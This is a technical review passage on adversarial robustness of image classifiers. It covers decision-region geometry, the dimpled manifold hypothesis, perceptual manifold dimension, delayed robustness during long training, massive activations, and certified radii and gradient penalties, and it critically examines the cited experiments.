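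On a larger scale, the region that a network assigns to a class seems to be a single connected piece. Fawzi and his co-authors took 1,000 pairs of points with the same predicted label in an ImageNet network and looked for a path between them that never leaves the region. They repeated this with adversarial examples and with perturbed noise as the second point. They found a path for every kind of pair, on average about 0.01% longer than the straight line. A single detour that added this much length would leave the line by less than 1% of the distance between the points. They checked closely spaced points along each path, so they could have missed a very thin slice of another region. The straight line often crosses other regions, since a random point between two images of a class kept the label only about 80% of the time. A photograph of a puma and an adversarial example labelled "puma" therefore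 lie in the same connected region, even if the second is a picture of something else.

### Margins by frequency band

Ortiz-Jiménez and his co-authors connected fragile directions with image content using the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are slow changes in brightness across the image, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. The researchers ran DeepFool within one band of frequencies at a time.

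MNIST and ImageNet networks had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies, while CIFAR-10 networks had fairly even margins across the spectrum. These differences disappeared when the margins were measured along random directions instead of frequencies.

The pattern of margins could come from the architecture or from the data. To test this, new networks were trained on images whose low and high frequencies had been swapped. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins largely swapped as well, so the data determines which directions are fragile.

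A second control used CIFAR-10 images with the higher frequencies removed, keeping a 16 × 16 block of the 32 × 32 frequencies. A DenseNet-121 (a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block) trained on these images had very large margins at high frequencies. In the highest band, the margin was above 5 for 95% of test images. Its accuracy on the original test images was 89.67%, compared with 93.03% after ordinary training. An already trained network developed the same large margins after a few more epochs on filtered images.

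Clean training can therefore make a network robust along most directions while lowering accuracy by about three percentage points. The overall margin probably grows much less than the margin along those directions, because an attacker can still use the low frequencies. Suppose the boundary is flat and its normal is spread evenly over all frequencies. If the filter removes the normal's components in three quarters of the frequencies and the other components stay the same, the normal's length halves. The overall margin then only doubles, for example from 0.3 to 0.6.

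This result seems to conflict with the theorem by Melamed and colleagues, in which training leaves the initial random weights unchanged in directions where the data does not vary. Their network is fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, and small patches of a filtered photograph can still vary slightly in every direction. Training therefore probably continues to adjust all the filter weights, although nobody has tested this explanation on these networks.

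A synthetic experiment shows how training on clean data can produce the more fragile of two solutions. Each example has 100 coordinates. The first is a or −a, depending on the label. Examples of the two classes alternate at intervals of 10 along the second, and the other coordinates are noise. A network can separate the classes along the first coordinate with a single flat boundary and a margin of at most a, or along the second with 11 parallel boundaries and a margin of 5.

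Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that for a below 0.2, the network used the second coordinate and almost ignored the first. For a above 0.5, it suddenly switched to the first. At a = 1, its margin was therefore at most 1, although using the second coordinate would have given a margin of about 5. Test accuracy was 100% whichever coordinate the network used. They suggest that training tends to connect examples of the same class by straight paths where possible.

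### Comparing architectures

The same research group trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings. The table gives their accuracies in percent. The last column is for separate copies that were trained adversarially and attacked with ℓ2 perturbations of length 1.

| Network | Clean images | Images without high frequencies | Under attack, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
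| VGG-19 | 89.39 | 61.40 | 50.15 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05 | 46.99 | 52.38 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03 | 27.45 | 54.86 |

The most accurate ordinary network depended most on the high frequencies. The filtered images are not adversarial, so the middle column does not rank the networks by robustness. Margins followed a similar trend across frequencies in all three networks, and the networks' accuracies after adversarial training differed by less than five percentage points. Architecture had a much smaller effect here than the training data or method.

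All three networks are convolutional. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and exchanges information between all of them from the first layer on. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli measured several vision transformers as well as convolutional networks, but these networks were also trained differently, so the measurements do not isolate the effect of the architecture.

### The dimpled manifold account

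Shamir and his co-authors propose a single geometric picture for why adversarial examples are so close. Training judges the boundary only at points near the image manifold, so the network can use the off-manifold directions freely. In their account, training has two phases:

- In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the boundary moves until it lies very close to the whole image manifold.
- In the dimpling phase, which is usually slower, the boundary develops shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training image on the correct side.

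Red and blue dots on a sheet of paper inside a box can represent images of two classes. According to the dimpled manifold account, the decision boundary is a second, slightly wavy sheet that passes just below the red dots and just above the blue ones, rather than a set of vertical walls between the colours. An attacker could then get a red dot misclassified by moving it down a tiny amount, in a direction that has nothing to do with what blue images look like.

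The dimpled manifold model explains why adversarial perturbations are small and usually look like noise. It also gives another reading of the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on perturbed, seemingly mislabelled images. The perturbation moves images of one class below the decision boundary and images of the other class above it, and their labels change to match. A new network trained on these displaced points learns a boundary close to the original one, so it classifies ordinary images correctly. On this account, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples in the boundary.

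Shamir and colleagues trained small networks on points in a plane inside a three-dimensional cube. The boundary did first approach the plane and then develop dimples. The plane was at height 0.5, so every training point had the same nonzero third coordinate. Gradient descent could therefore change the weights for that coordinate, which is impossible in the setting of the theorem by Melamed and colleagues. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. But the distance was already quite small before training, because a random boundary in many dimensions tends to pass close to most points.

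Their main test on real images compares perturbations on and off the manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it. They then reran their attack, allowing only steps along the approximate manifold. The first two rows of the table give average ℓ2 distances, and the other rows compare the ratio of these distances with two predictions.

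| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted attack | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Attack along the manifold | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.85 |
| Measured ratio | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Prediction for a flat boundary | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Prediction for random directions | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

The flat-boundary prediction comes from the share of the unrestricted perturbation's length that lies along the manifold. The prediction is close to the measured ratio in all three cases, so a flat boundary explains the difference between the two attacks quite well. The last row gives the ratio for a random set of directions with as many dimensions as the manifold (16, 128 and 3,584).

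These figures only weakly support the claim that networks prefer off-manifold directions. Adversarial perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but so is almost any direction when the manifold has so few dimensions. On MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations are less perpendicular than random ones. They are slightly more perpendicular only on CIFAR-10, where the measurement is coarse because the attack along the manifold moved in steps of 1.2. Its average of 1.87 may therefore be far too high.

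The autoencoder also approximates the image manifold only roughly. Shamir and his co-authors report that the reconstructed CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, about 26 times the distance to the decision boundary. So the directions along the manifold at the reconstruction may differ from those at the actual image. Still, the perturbations along the manifold looked meaningful. One reshaped a plane's wings and nose to resemble a bird, for example, which suggests that the autoencoder captured some of the right directions.

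Other results suggest that off-manifold directions alone do not explain fragility. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks along an approximate manifold, obtained in one case from a generative model, succeed more often than attacks off it. This conflicts with the distances above, perhaps because the studies used different approximations of the unknown true manifold or different limits on the perturbation. In *Adversarial Spheres*, the data manifold was known exactly, and the network made errors on it. The small margins at low frequencies on ImageNet are also hard to explain by off-manifold directions, because natural images vary most at low frequencies.

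The curvature measurements support the account better. For LeNet and NiN, a smaller share of the difference between photographs lay along the fragile directions than of random noise. That share would be large if the fragile directions were those that turn one photograph into another. A plausible reading of all these results is that networks are fragile along many directions, and that most of these are off the manifold because most directions are.

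### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues look at the whole region that a network assigns to a class, including points far from any photograph. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class c as all inputs to which it assigns that class with high confidence:

{x in the cube of possible images : p(c | x) > 0.9}

To draw a sample, they start with an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly take a small step along the gradient of log p(c | x), resetting any pixel value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. They stop when p(c | x) exceeds 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of a large set of samples in two ways.

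The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues λ of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

If ten directions have equal variance and the others none, the ratio is 10. If all 3,072 directions have equal variance, it is 3,072.

The two-nearest-neighbours method (2NN) estimates the dimension d of a manifold using the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sample to its closest and second closest neighbours. The probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds t is t⁻ᵈ, so the median ratio is 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.0014 for d = 500. The method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so its results for high-dimensional manifolds are lower bounds.

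For an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 and the 2NN estimate was at least 500. For photographs of one class, the values were about 10 and 20, respectively. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs.

Salvatore and his co-authors also tested CLIP, a network that learns to match images with text. For a CLIP vision transformer, they defined the region by the similarity between the image and a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". The participation ratio was over 135,000. It was just as high for a string of random letters, so the high dimension does not depend on the meaning of the phrase.

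They call this difference between networks and photographs exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They hypothesize that the region for each class fills so much of the space that every image is close to every class.

### The ellipsoid formula

To relate dimension to distance, they model the region as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point of the cube to the ellipsoid is approximately

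(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Here R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Each coordinate of the point and of the centre has variance 1/12, so their difference has variance 1/6. The first term is the squared distance in the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and the second is the distance that remains in the other d directions.

In the simulation, the semi-axes have random lengths between 6 and 30, which gives R ≈ 19.3. For d = 20 and D = 3,072, √(d/6) is about 1.8, well below R, so the second term is zero. The first term is 3,052/6, so the squared distance is about 509, nearly the same as the 512 between two random points.

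For d = 3,072, the first term is zero and √(d/6) is 22.6. The formula gives (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, but Salvatore and his co-authors report about 50. Finding the closest point on such an ellipsoid numerically gives about 52, so their value is right. The formula is too low because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere of radius R and so ignores the short axes, along which the surface stays far from the point.

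Increasing the dimension from 20 to 3,072 reduces the distance from 22.6 to about 7.2. But an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has an average margin of about 0.30, so even a full-dimensional ellipsoid of this size is much too far away to explain adversarial examples.

The formula depends on a region's size as well as its dimension. A ball of radius 0.001 has all 3,072 dimensions and a participation ratio of 3,072, but a typical random point is about 22.6 away from it. A high dimension implies a short distance only if the region is also wide in most directions.

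### The test on 18 networks

The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional regions that lie farther from random points. Salvatore and his co-authors tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Both predictions held. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250 and the 2NN estimate about 150. The squared distance from the starting noise to the sample was about 600 for the regions of lowest dimension and close to zero for those of highest dimension. The ImageNet networks they tested showed the same trends.

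All the CIFAR-10 networks except the ordinary WideResNet used some form of adversarial training. The comparison therefore does not show whether partially robust networks trained only on clean data also have regions of lower dimension.

Individual classes also fit the hypothesis less well than the averages. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, about 1% below the ordinary network's typical value. Its lowest value was 1,397, for dogs. A network can therefore be considerably robust at 8/255 even if the region for at least one class is almost full-dimensional.

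### What the dimension estimates measure

The samples start as uniform noise, which has equal variance in every direction. If the gradient steps barely move them, they keep that variance whatever the shape of the region. For a million samples of pure noise in 3,072 dimensions, the expected participation ratio is 3,072/(1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or about 3,063. The measured value for the ordinary network, with up to a million samples, was about 3,060. A rough calculation for pure noise also gives a 2NN estimate of about 460, similar to the measured lower bound of 500.

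These samples are still essentially noise by other measures too. Their eigenvalues cluster around 0.1, close to the 0.083 of uniform noise, and their power is the same at all spatial frequencies, whereas the power of natural images falls steeply with frequency. The estimates for the ordinary network therefore measure little more than how close its region is to nearly every noise image.

A control with a different starting set would distinguish the effect of the region's shape from that of the noise's shape. If the samples started as images of a single colour, each described by three numbers, they would form a set of about three dimensions even inside a region that fills most of the space, because plain gradient ascent always takes the same starting image to the same end point. Salvatore and his co-authors started from natural images in one test, and the resulting distances were slightly shorter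 than those from noise but correlated strongly with them. This supports using noise to compare distances, but they do not report the dimension of the samples that started from natural images.

Strictly, the dimension of a perceptual manifold is 3,072 for every network. The probability p(c | x) changes continuously with the image, so any point where it exceeds 0.9 is surrounded by a small ball where it also does. The same is true of people, who still recognize a cat when each pixel changes imperceptibly. The dimension estimates of 10 and 20 describe the photographs in a dataset, which are a small part of what people would call a cat. Comparing them with the network's whole region exaggerates the difference between networks and people.

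The threshold of 0.9 also makes the test depend on a network's confidence, which can change without affecting its robustness. Dividing all logits by 100 changes no prediction and no adversarial example, but in a ten-class network whose largest lead is 110, it reduces the highest probability to about 0.25, so every perceptual manifold becomes empty. The robust networks in the test typically have confidences of 60% to 70% on test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. Reaching 0.9 is harder for the robust networks, so their samples have to move farther from the noise. Some of the correlation with robustness may therefore come from confidence alone. Repeating the test with a threshold adjusted to each network's typical confidence would show how much.

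The dimension estimate used here depends largely on how far an image must move to enter another class's region. An image is vulnerable if that distance is short. When the distance is also short for noise images, the samples stay close to their starting points and the participation ratio stays near its maximum. The correlation between distance and estimated dimension therefore cannot show that high dimension causes the short distance.

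The samples from the most robust networks are more informative because they have moved far from the noise. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, people could recognize some of the samples for the horse, dog and deer classes, which had participation ratios of only 140, 133 and 80. Yet the main directions of variation in robust networks' samples matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance. Even the most robust networks therefore assign high confidence to many images that look nothing like their training photographs.

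## Robustness followed over the course of training

A network's decision regions keep changing throughout training, so its robustness may depend on when training stops. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) attacked networks throughout unusually long training runs on clean images. Accuracy under attack began to rise long after accuracy on clean test images had levelled off. They call this delayed robustness, by analogy with grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after a network has fitted its training data. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have failed, so a delayed rise in robustness on ordinary photographs would be a notable result.

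### The training runs

Humayun and colleagues trained several image classifiers:

- a fully connected network with four layers of 200 neurons, on only 1,000 MNIST images
- a network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes
- a narrow ResNet18 on CIFAR-10
- a standard ResNet18 on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes

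None of these networks used batch normalization, a common component that shifts and rescales each neuron's input to a standard mean and variance. Only the MNIST networks were trained with weight decay. The attack was PGD in the ℓ∞ norm at six radii from 0.03 to 0.20, with a step size of 0.0156 and 100 steps on MNIST or 10 on the other datasets.

The ResNet18's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and almost equalled its clean accuracy after 200,000. Those 200,000 steps amount to 256 passes through the training images in batches of 64, or about 2,000 in batches of 512. On MNIST, the rise also began after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 passes through the training images.

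Humayun and colleagues describe the near-equality on CIFAR-10 without stating its radius or the scale of the pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.03 is 7.7 on the 0 to 255 scale, close to the usual radius of 8. If they run from −1 to 1, it is 3.8, and if they are in units of their standard deviation, it is about 1.9. The step size of 4/256 suggests the first scale but doesn't prove it.

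On that scale, the claim would be extraordinary, because this clean-only network would lose almost no accuracy at 8/255, while the adversarially trained network reported by Yu and colleagues loses 25 percentage points. It is more likely that PGD missed adversarial examples or that the perturbations were smaller than they appear.

Ten steps are also too few for the largest radii. If the attack starts at the clean image, it can change each value by at most 10 × 0.0156 = 0.156. This is below the limits of 0.16 and 0.20, so the attacks at these two radii are identical.

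### Counting neuron boundaries

The proposed explanation for delayed robustness starts from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each neuron switches on or off where its input w·x + b is zero, and these boundaries divide image space into regions. Within each region, the network computes f(x) = Ax + c, with a fixed matrix A and vector c.

Counting all the regions near an image is intractable for a large network. Humayun and colleagues instead count the neuron boundaries that cut through a small neighbourhood of the image, and call the result local complexity:

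1. Pick P random directions v₁, …, v_P of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. P is usually 25.
2. Form the 2P points x + r·v_p and x − r·v_p, which are the corners of a small neighbourhood of the image x. The radius r is usually 0.005.
3. Feed all corners into the first layer. Count each neuron whose input is positive at some corners and negative at others.
4. Apply the ReLU, treat the outputs as the corners of a neighbourhood in the next layer, and count again.
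5. Add up the counts from all layers, and average over about 1,000 images.

The count is exact in the first layer, because a neuron's input there is largest and smallest at corners of the neighbourhood. It is approximate in deeper layers, because earlier layers have distorted the neighbourhood. On a small MNIST network, the count changed during training in a similar way to an exact count of linear regions.

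In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is nearly parallel to any given boundary, so the corners of the neighbourhood get only about 0.0002 closer to a first-layer boundary than the image is. That is less than a thousandth of the average margin of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. However, Humayun and colleagues report similar curves for larger neighbourhoods.

Local complexity typically fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training images, and then fell again. Humayun and colleagues call the last phase region migration, because the neuron boundaries move away from the images and gather near the decision boundary. In one MNIST network, they counted linear regions in two-dimensional slices of equal area. Two slices near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and two farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

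Region migration always began before accuracy under attack rose. Humayun and colleagues conclude that the network becomes robust because it becomes linear in a larger area around each image, but they don't know why this happens so late. Robustness rose earlier with deeper or wider networks, larger batches or more training images. Random labels and stronger weight decay delayed the rise.

Batch normalization prevented the rise or greatly delayed it. Humayun and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to keep neuron boundaries close to the data. Batch normalization subtracts the mean of w·v over a layer's inputs v, which puts the neuron's boundary where w·v equals its mean. The average squared distance from the inputs to the boundary is then σ²/‖w‖², where σ² is the variance of w·v, and this is the smallest average for any parallel boundary. The network can still learn to shift the boundaries.

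### Why a large linear region can have a small margin

Local complexity measures how often the slope changes near an image, while the margin depends on the slope itself. Suppose the network is linear within an ℓ2 distance R of an image. Let F_k be the lead of the predicted class's logit over that of class k. Then

margin ≥ min(R, min over k of F_k/‖∇F_k‖₂)

If the second term is smaller than R, the margin equals that term. With a lead of 5 and a gradient of length 50, the margin is 0.1, even if the linear region extends a hundred times as far. A linear classifier has no neuron boundaries, so its local complexity is zero everywhere. Yet one linear classifier in the earlier example with 3,071 free weights had a margin of 0.036, although a margin of 1 was possible.

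Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove a connection between local complexity and slope. They define local complexity as a density of neuron boundaries, and total variation as the average length of the output's gradient over the data. Apart from correction terms, they show that

total variation ≤ constant × C × local complexity

C is the largest Lipschitz constant among the parts of the network that follow each layer. If C grows while local complexity falls, the gradient may stay the same or increase. For example, multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes C ten times larger without moving any neuron boundaries. In a repeat of the MNIST experiment, total variation and local complexity both fell as robustness rose, but Patel and Montúfar found a more complicated relation in other runs.

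Even a small gradient does not guarantee a large margin. Suppose the decision boundary is 0.3 away from an image and the lead is 3. In one network, the lead falls evenly to zero, with a slope of 10. In another, it stays at 3 until the last 0.01, where it drops to zero with a slope of 300. Both have a margin of 0.3, but PGD has no gradient to follow in the second until it is almost at the boundary.

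The second network resembles the outcome of region migration, with a flat area around the image and a steep change near the decision boundary. Patel and Montúfar point out that small gradients make it harder for attacks such as PGD to find adversarial examples. They count this in favour of robustness, but it could equally be gradient masking. Their proof that a small total variation rules out nearby adversarial examples covers only inputs that consist of a single number.

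### Growing logits

Long training can also make PGD fail without changing any decision region. The weights can keep growing after the network has fitted its training images, until the logits are so large that the gradient PGD relies on vanishes. In the seven-layer network, multiplying all the weights by 1.5 multiplies the logits by 1.5⁷, or about 17, if the biases have little effect. A logit lead of 6.5 then becomes 111, which is past that point.

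Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, makes such growth easier. It divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so the weights keep moving at a similar speed until the gradient is extremely small. Without weight decay, weights can grow for a very long time. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) followed an MNIST network for 10 million steps, and its weights were still growing when its test accuracy collapsed to about 50%.

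Tsilivis and colleagues observed a similar delay with their optimized training images, and the apparent robustness vanished under AutoAttack, which fits this explanation. The effect of batch normalization fits it too, because with batch normalization after every convolution, the size of the convolutional weights no longer affects the output and the logits have fewer ways to grow. The batch normalization experiment therefore cannot distinguish real robustness from saturated logits.

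However, saturation is unlikely to explain the MNIST result. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) follow the settings of Humayun and colleagues and train their MNIST networks with squared error, which penalizes logits that overshoot a fixed target and so does not push them to keep growing. Accuracy under attack still rose late in training. Rerunning PGD with rescaled logits at several points in training would show how much of the ResNet18's rise on CIFAR-10 comes from saturation.

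### Massive activations

Fahradyan and colleagues propose that massive activations cause region migration. These are a handful of values in a layer's output that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first noticed them in large language models. The team also found them in fully connected networks, a ResNet18 and vision transformers, where they emerged as local complexity fell and robustness rose.

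The argument concerns the distance from a layer's input h to a neuron's boundary, |w·h + b|/‖w‖. Let h_k be the massive activation, h′ the vector of all other entries, and w_k and w′ the neuron's corresponding weights.

1. Because h_k dominates, ‖h′‖ is less than η|h_k| for some small η.
2. The other entries can therefore change w·h by at most η‖w′‖|h_k|.
3. The distance to the boundary is at least (|h_k|(|w_k| − η‖w′‖) − |b|)/‖w‖.

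If |w_k| is larger than η‖w′‖, this lower bound grows with the massive activation. For a neuron with ‖w‖ = 1, w_k = 0.3 and b = 0, the distance is at least about 205 when the massive activation is 1,000 and η = 0.1.

The condition on w_k has to hold for every neuron in the layer. In a layer with 200 inputs and 200 neurons with random weights, some neuron will typically have a w_k so small that the massive activation would have to be more than 2,000 times the length of h′. Trained weights may make the condition easier to meet.

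Each layer can stretch a perturbation, so a distance between hidden representations is also not a distance between images. A second theorem by Fahradyan and colleagues accounts for this stretching in networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. It assumes that a perturbation can grow by a factor of 1 + α per layer, where α is the most that any layer's weights can stretch a vector. With α = 1, a perturbation could be 131,000 times as long at the 18th layer, and the massive activation has to be large enough to compensate.

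Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem only guarantees that the image is away from neuron boundaries. The decision boundary is where two logits are equal, and it can pass through the middle of a linear region.

Fahradyan and colleagues tested whether massive activations cause region migration by setting the four largest activations of ViT Tiny, a small vision transformer, to zero. This lowers clean accuracy, so they measured consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are correct.

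| Change to ViT Tiny | Clean accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| Four largest activations set to zero | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| Four random activations set to zero | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |

Removing the massive activations clearly raises local complexity and makes predictions easier to change. But it also lowers clean accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and a network damaged this way may give its top class a smaller lead over the others, which would make its predictions easier for an attacker to change. Zeroing four random activations is a weak control because it does almost no damage. A better control would disturb other activations until clean accuracy fell by the same amount. The sample may also be small, since the percentages in the first two rows are all multiples of 1/128. With 128 images, each figure would have a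 margin of error of about eight points, but the drop in consistency would still be too large to be due to chance.

### What AutoAttack settles

Fahradyan and colleagues measured robustness with AutoAttack to rule out gradient masking. The radius was 0.03 on MNIST, a tenth of the usual 0.3, and only 0.0025 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0025 is about 0.6 of a step on the 0 to 255 scale.

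An ℓ∞ perturbation of this size has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.14 on CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues needed an average ℓ2 length of 0.30 to change an ordinary network's predictions, so such a network probably resists these smaller perturbations on many images without unusually long training. ViT Tiny was not very robust even with its massive activations intact. If the suppression test used the same radius, the attack changed 60% of its predictions.

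Saturated logits cannot explain the accuracy that remains under AutoAttack, because AutoAttack's logit-ratio loss avoids that problem. These results therefore support a late rise in robustness at very small radii. They do not show that any of the CIFAR-10 networks is robust at 8/255, a radius more than twelve times as large. Humayun and colleagues also report a late rise in accuracy under AutoAttack in one experiment, but this does not establish that clean and robust accuracy were nearly equal in their ResNet18.

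Fahradyan and colleagues used a weaker version of AutoAttack than the standard one, with 10 steps instead of 100 for the gradient attacks and 2,000 queries instead of 5,000 for Square Attack. This matters if the classifier's output is nearly flat around each image, because APGD and FAB then have little gradient to follow, and finding adversarial examples depends mainly on the shortened Square Attack.

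In another experiment, reported in *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), robustness fell during long training. The original study's three authors also co-wrote this paper. Walker and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 steps, or 9,000 passes through the data, with weight decay as the only regularization. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 declined as training went on. The network was trained with squared error, so growing logits are an unlikely cause. Walker and colleagues attribute the decline to the network's slope at the training images, which ordinary training does not keep small.

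The decline may depend on the small training set and the weight decay, since Humayun and colleagues found that both delay robustness. A longer run might have shown a later rise. Still, at least for training of this length, the result contradicts the claim in the original study's title that delayed robustness always occurs.

Neither Humayun and colleagues nor Fahradyan and colleagues report an adaptive attack. A simple one would save a copy of the network before region migration begins, compute adversarial examples on that copy, and test them on the final network. The early copy should have more useful gradients, and it may share many weaknesses with the final network because both come from the same run. If these examples fooled the final network where PGD and AutoAttack had failed, they would prove that its measured robustness was too high.

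## Smoothing by penalties and noise, and what can be proved

An attack tests only some points, and an ordinary network's output can change very quickly between them. A limit on how fast the output can change would make the attack unnecessary, because a small enough perturbation could not raise another class's score above the correct one's. Penalties and random noise during training encourage the output to change slowly, but they don't prove a limit for the trained network. A proof is possible if the classifier takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, or if no layer of the network can enlarge a perturbation.

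### From score gap to certified radius

Let F(x) be the list of class scores for an image x. If F has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of ℓ2 length r changes this list by a length of at most Lr. The label changes only when a rival's score catches up with the top score. The shortest change that achieves this lowers the top score by half the gap and raises the rival's by the other half, and it has length gap/√2. The label is therefore constant within a distance of

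(top score − best rival's score) / (√2 · L)

This distance is a certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a lead of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a lead of only 0.34, but its certified radius is about 0.24. The ResNet's lead is 30 times larger, but it shrinks by about 146 per unit of distance.

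A certified radius guarantees that no smaller perturbation changes the classifier's label, but that label may be wrong. Certified accuracy at radius r is therefore the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that radius.

All convolutional and fully connected networks have a finite L, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large one. An easy estimate is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. If each of 20 layers can double the length of a perturbation, the product is about a million, and a lead of 10 certifies a radius of 0.000007. The true constant may be far smaller, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretched. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 2 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 2. Together they shrink every vector to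 a fifth of its length, but the product of their constants is 4.

### Penalising the input gradient

A cheaper approach is to keep the slope small at the training images and hope that it stays small around them. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small perturbation δ,

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ

If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the largest possible g·δ is ε‖g‖₁, by the same argument as for a linear classifier. To first order, the worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to reduce is therefore

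loss(x) + ε‖g‖₁

This expression depends only on the clean image, so minimising it doesn't require a search for adversarial examples. It does require differentiating the gradient with respect to the weights.

Earlier studies of such penalties found much less robustness than adversarial training gives, or tested only small datasets. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested such a penalty on ImageNet with a Swin transformer, a vision transformer that uses smooth activation functions. They trained an ordinarily trained network for another 100 epochs. For ε = 4/255, they gave the loss a weight of 0.8 and the penalty a weight of 1.2, a ratio that corresponds to an attacker with ε = 6/255. The table gives accuracies in percent under AutoAttack at three ℓ∞ radii.

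| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial, at 4/255 | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalty gives 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, the usual radius for ImageNet. Training with the penalty takes 1.85 seconds per batch, compared with 2.94 for adversarial training with three attack steps and 0.75 for ordinary training.

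AutoAttack is particularly important here because a network could satisfy this penalty without becoming robust, by enlarging its logits until the loss gradient vanishes. The network's 51.58% is still only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, but saturated logits cannot explain it.

### The activation function matters

In a ResNet-50, the penalty's effect depended heavily on the activation function. With ReLU, clean accuracy fell to 16.94%, and only 6.82% of images were still classified correctly under AutoAttack at 4/255. With GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape, clean accuracy was 60.34% and accuracy under attack was 30.00%. Adversarial training was far less sensitive to the activation function, with accuracy under AutoAttack of 31.60% for ReLU and 32.64% for GeLU.

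Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to the kinks in ReLU. The slope is constant within each linear region, so its derivative does not reflect how moving a neuron boundary would change the slope at the image, and gradient descent on the penalty cannot account for this effect. They also needed an adaptive optimizer and a very small initial learning rate, because training otherwise collapsed even in smooth networks. Both findings could explain why earlier work dismissed the method.

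Another of their penalties concerns only the direction of the gradient. It rewards the network if the gradient of a class score is large where the image has edges and small in flat areas. The resulting Swin transformer had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255. They conclude that gradients resembling the image cause robustness and don't merely result from it. However, changing the direction may also have made the gradient smaller, in which case its size could be the real cause.

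### Where the first-order argument ends

The linear approximation leaves out curvature. Along a direction with slope s and curvature κ, moving a distance r changes the loss by about

s·r + κr²/2

The second term overtakes the first at a distance of r = 2s/κ. With s = 10 and κ = 20, this distance is 1. If the penalty reduces s to 1 and κ stays the same, it is 0.1. Reducing the slope at the image thus makes the linear approximation fail at a smaller distance, unless the curvature falls as well.

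The ImageNet results are consistent with this. The penalised network trails the adversarially trained one by 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255, so the gap roughly triples and then roughly quadruples as ε doubles. A neglected term in ε² would grow in much the same way. The comparison is not entirely fair at the two smaller radii, because the adversarially trained network was trained for 4/255 and might do better at those radii if trained for a smaller one. Under PGD with 100 steps, the gap stayed below 10 points at every radius up to 32/255, where both networks had lost nearly all their accuracy.

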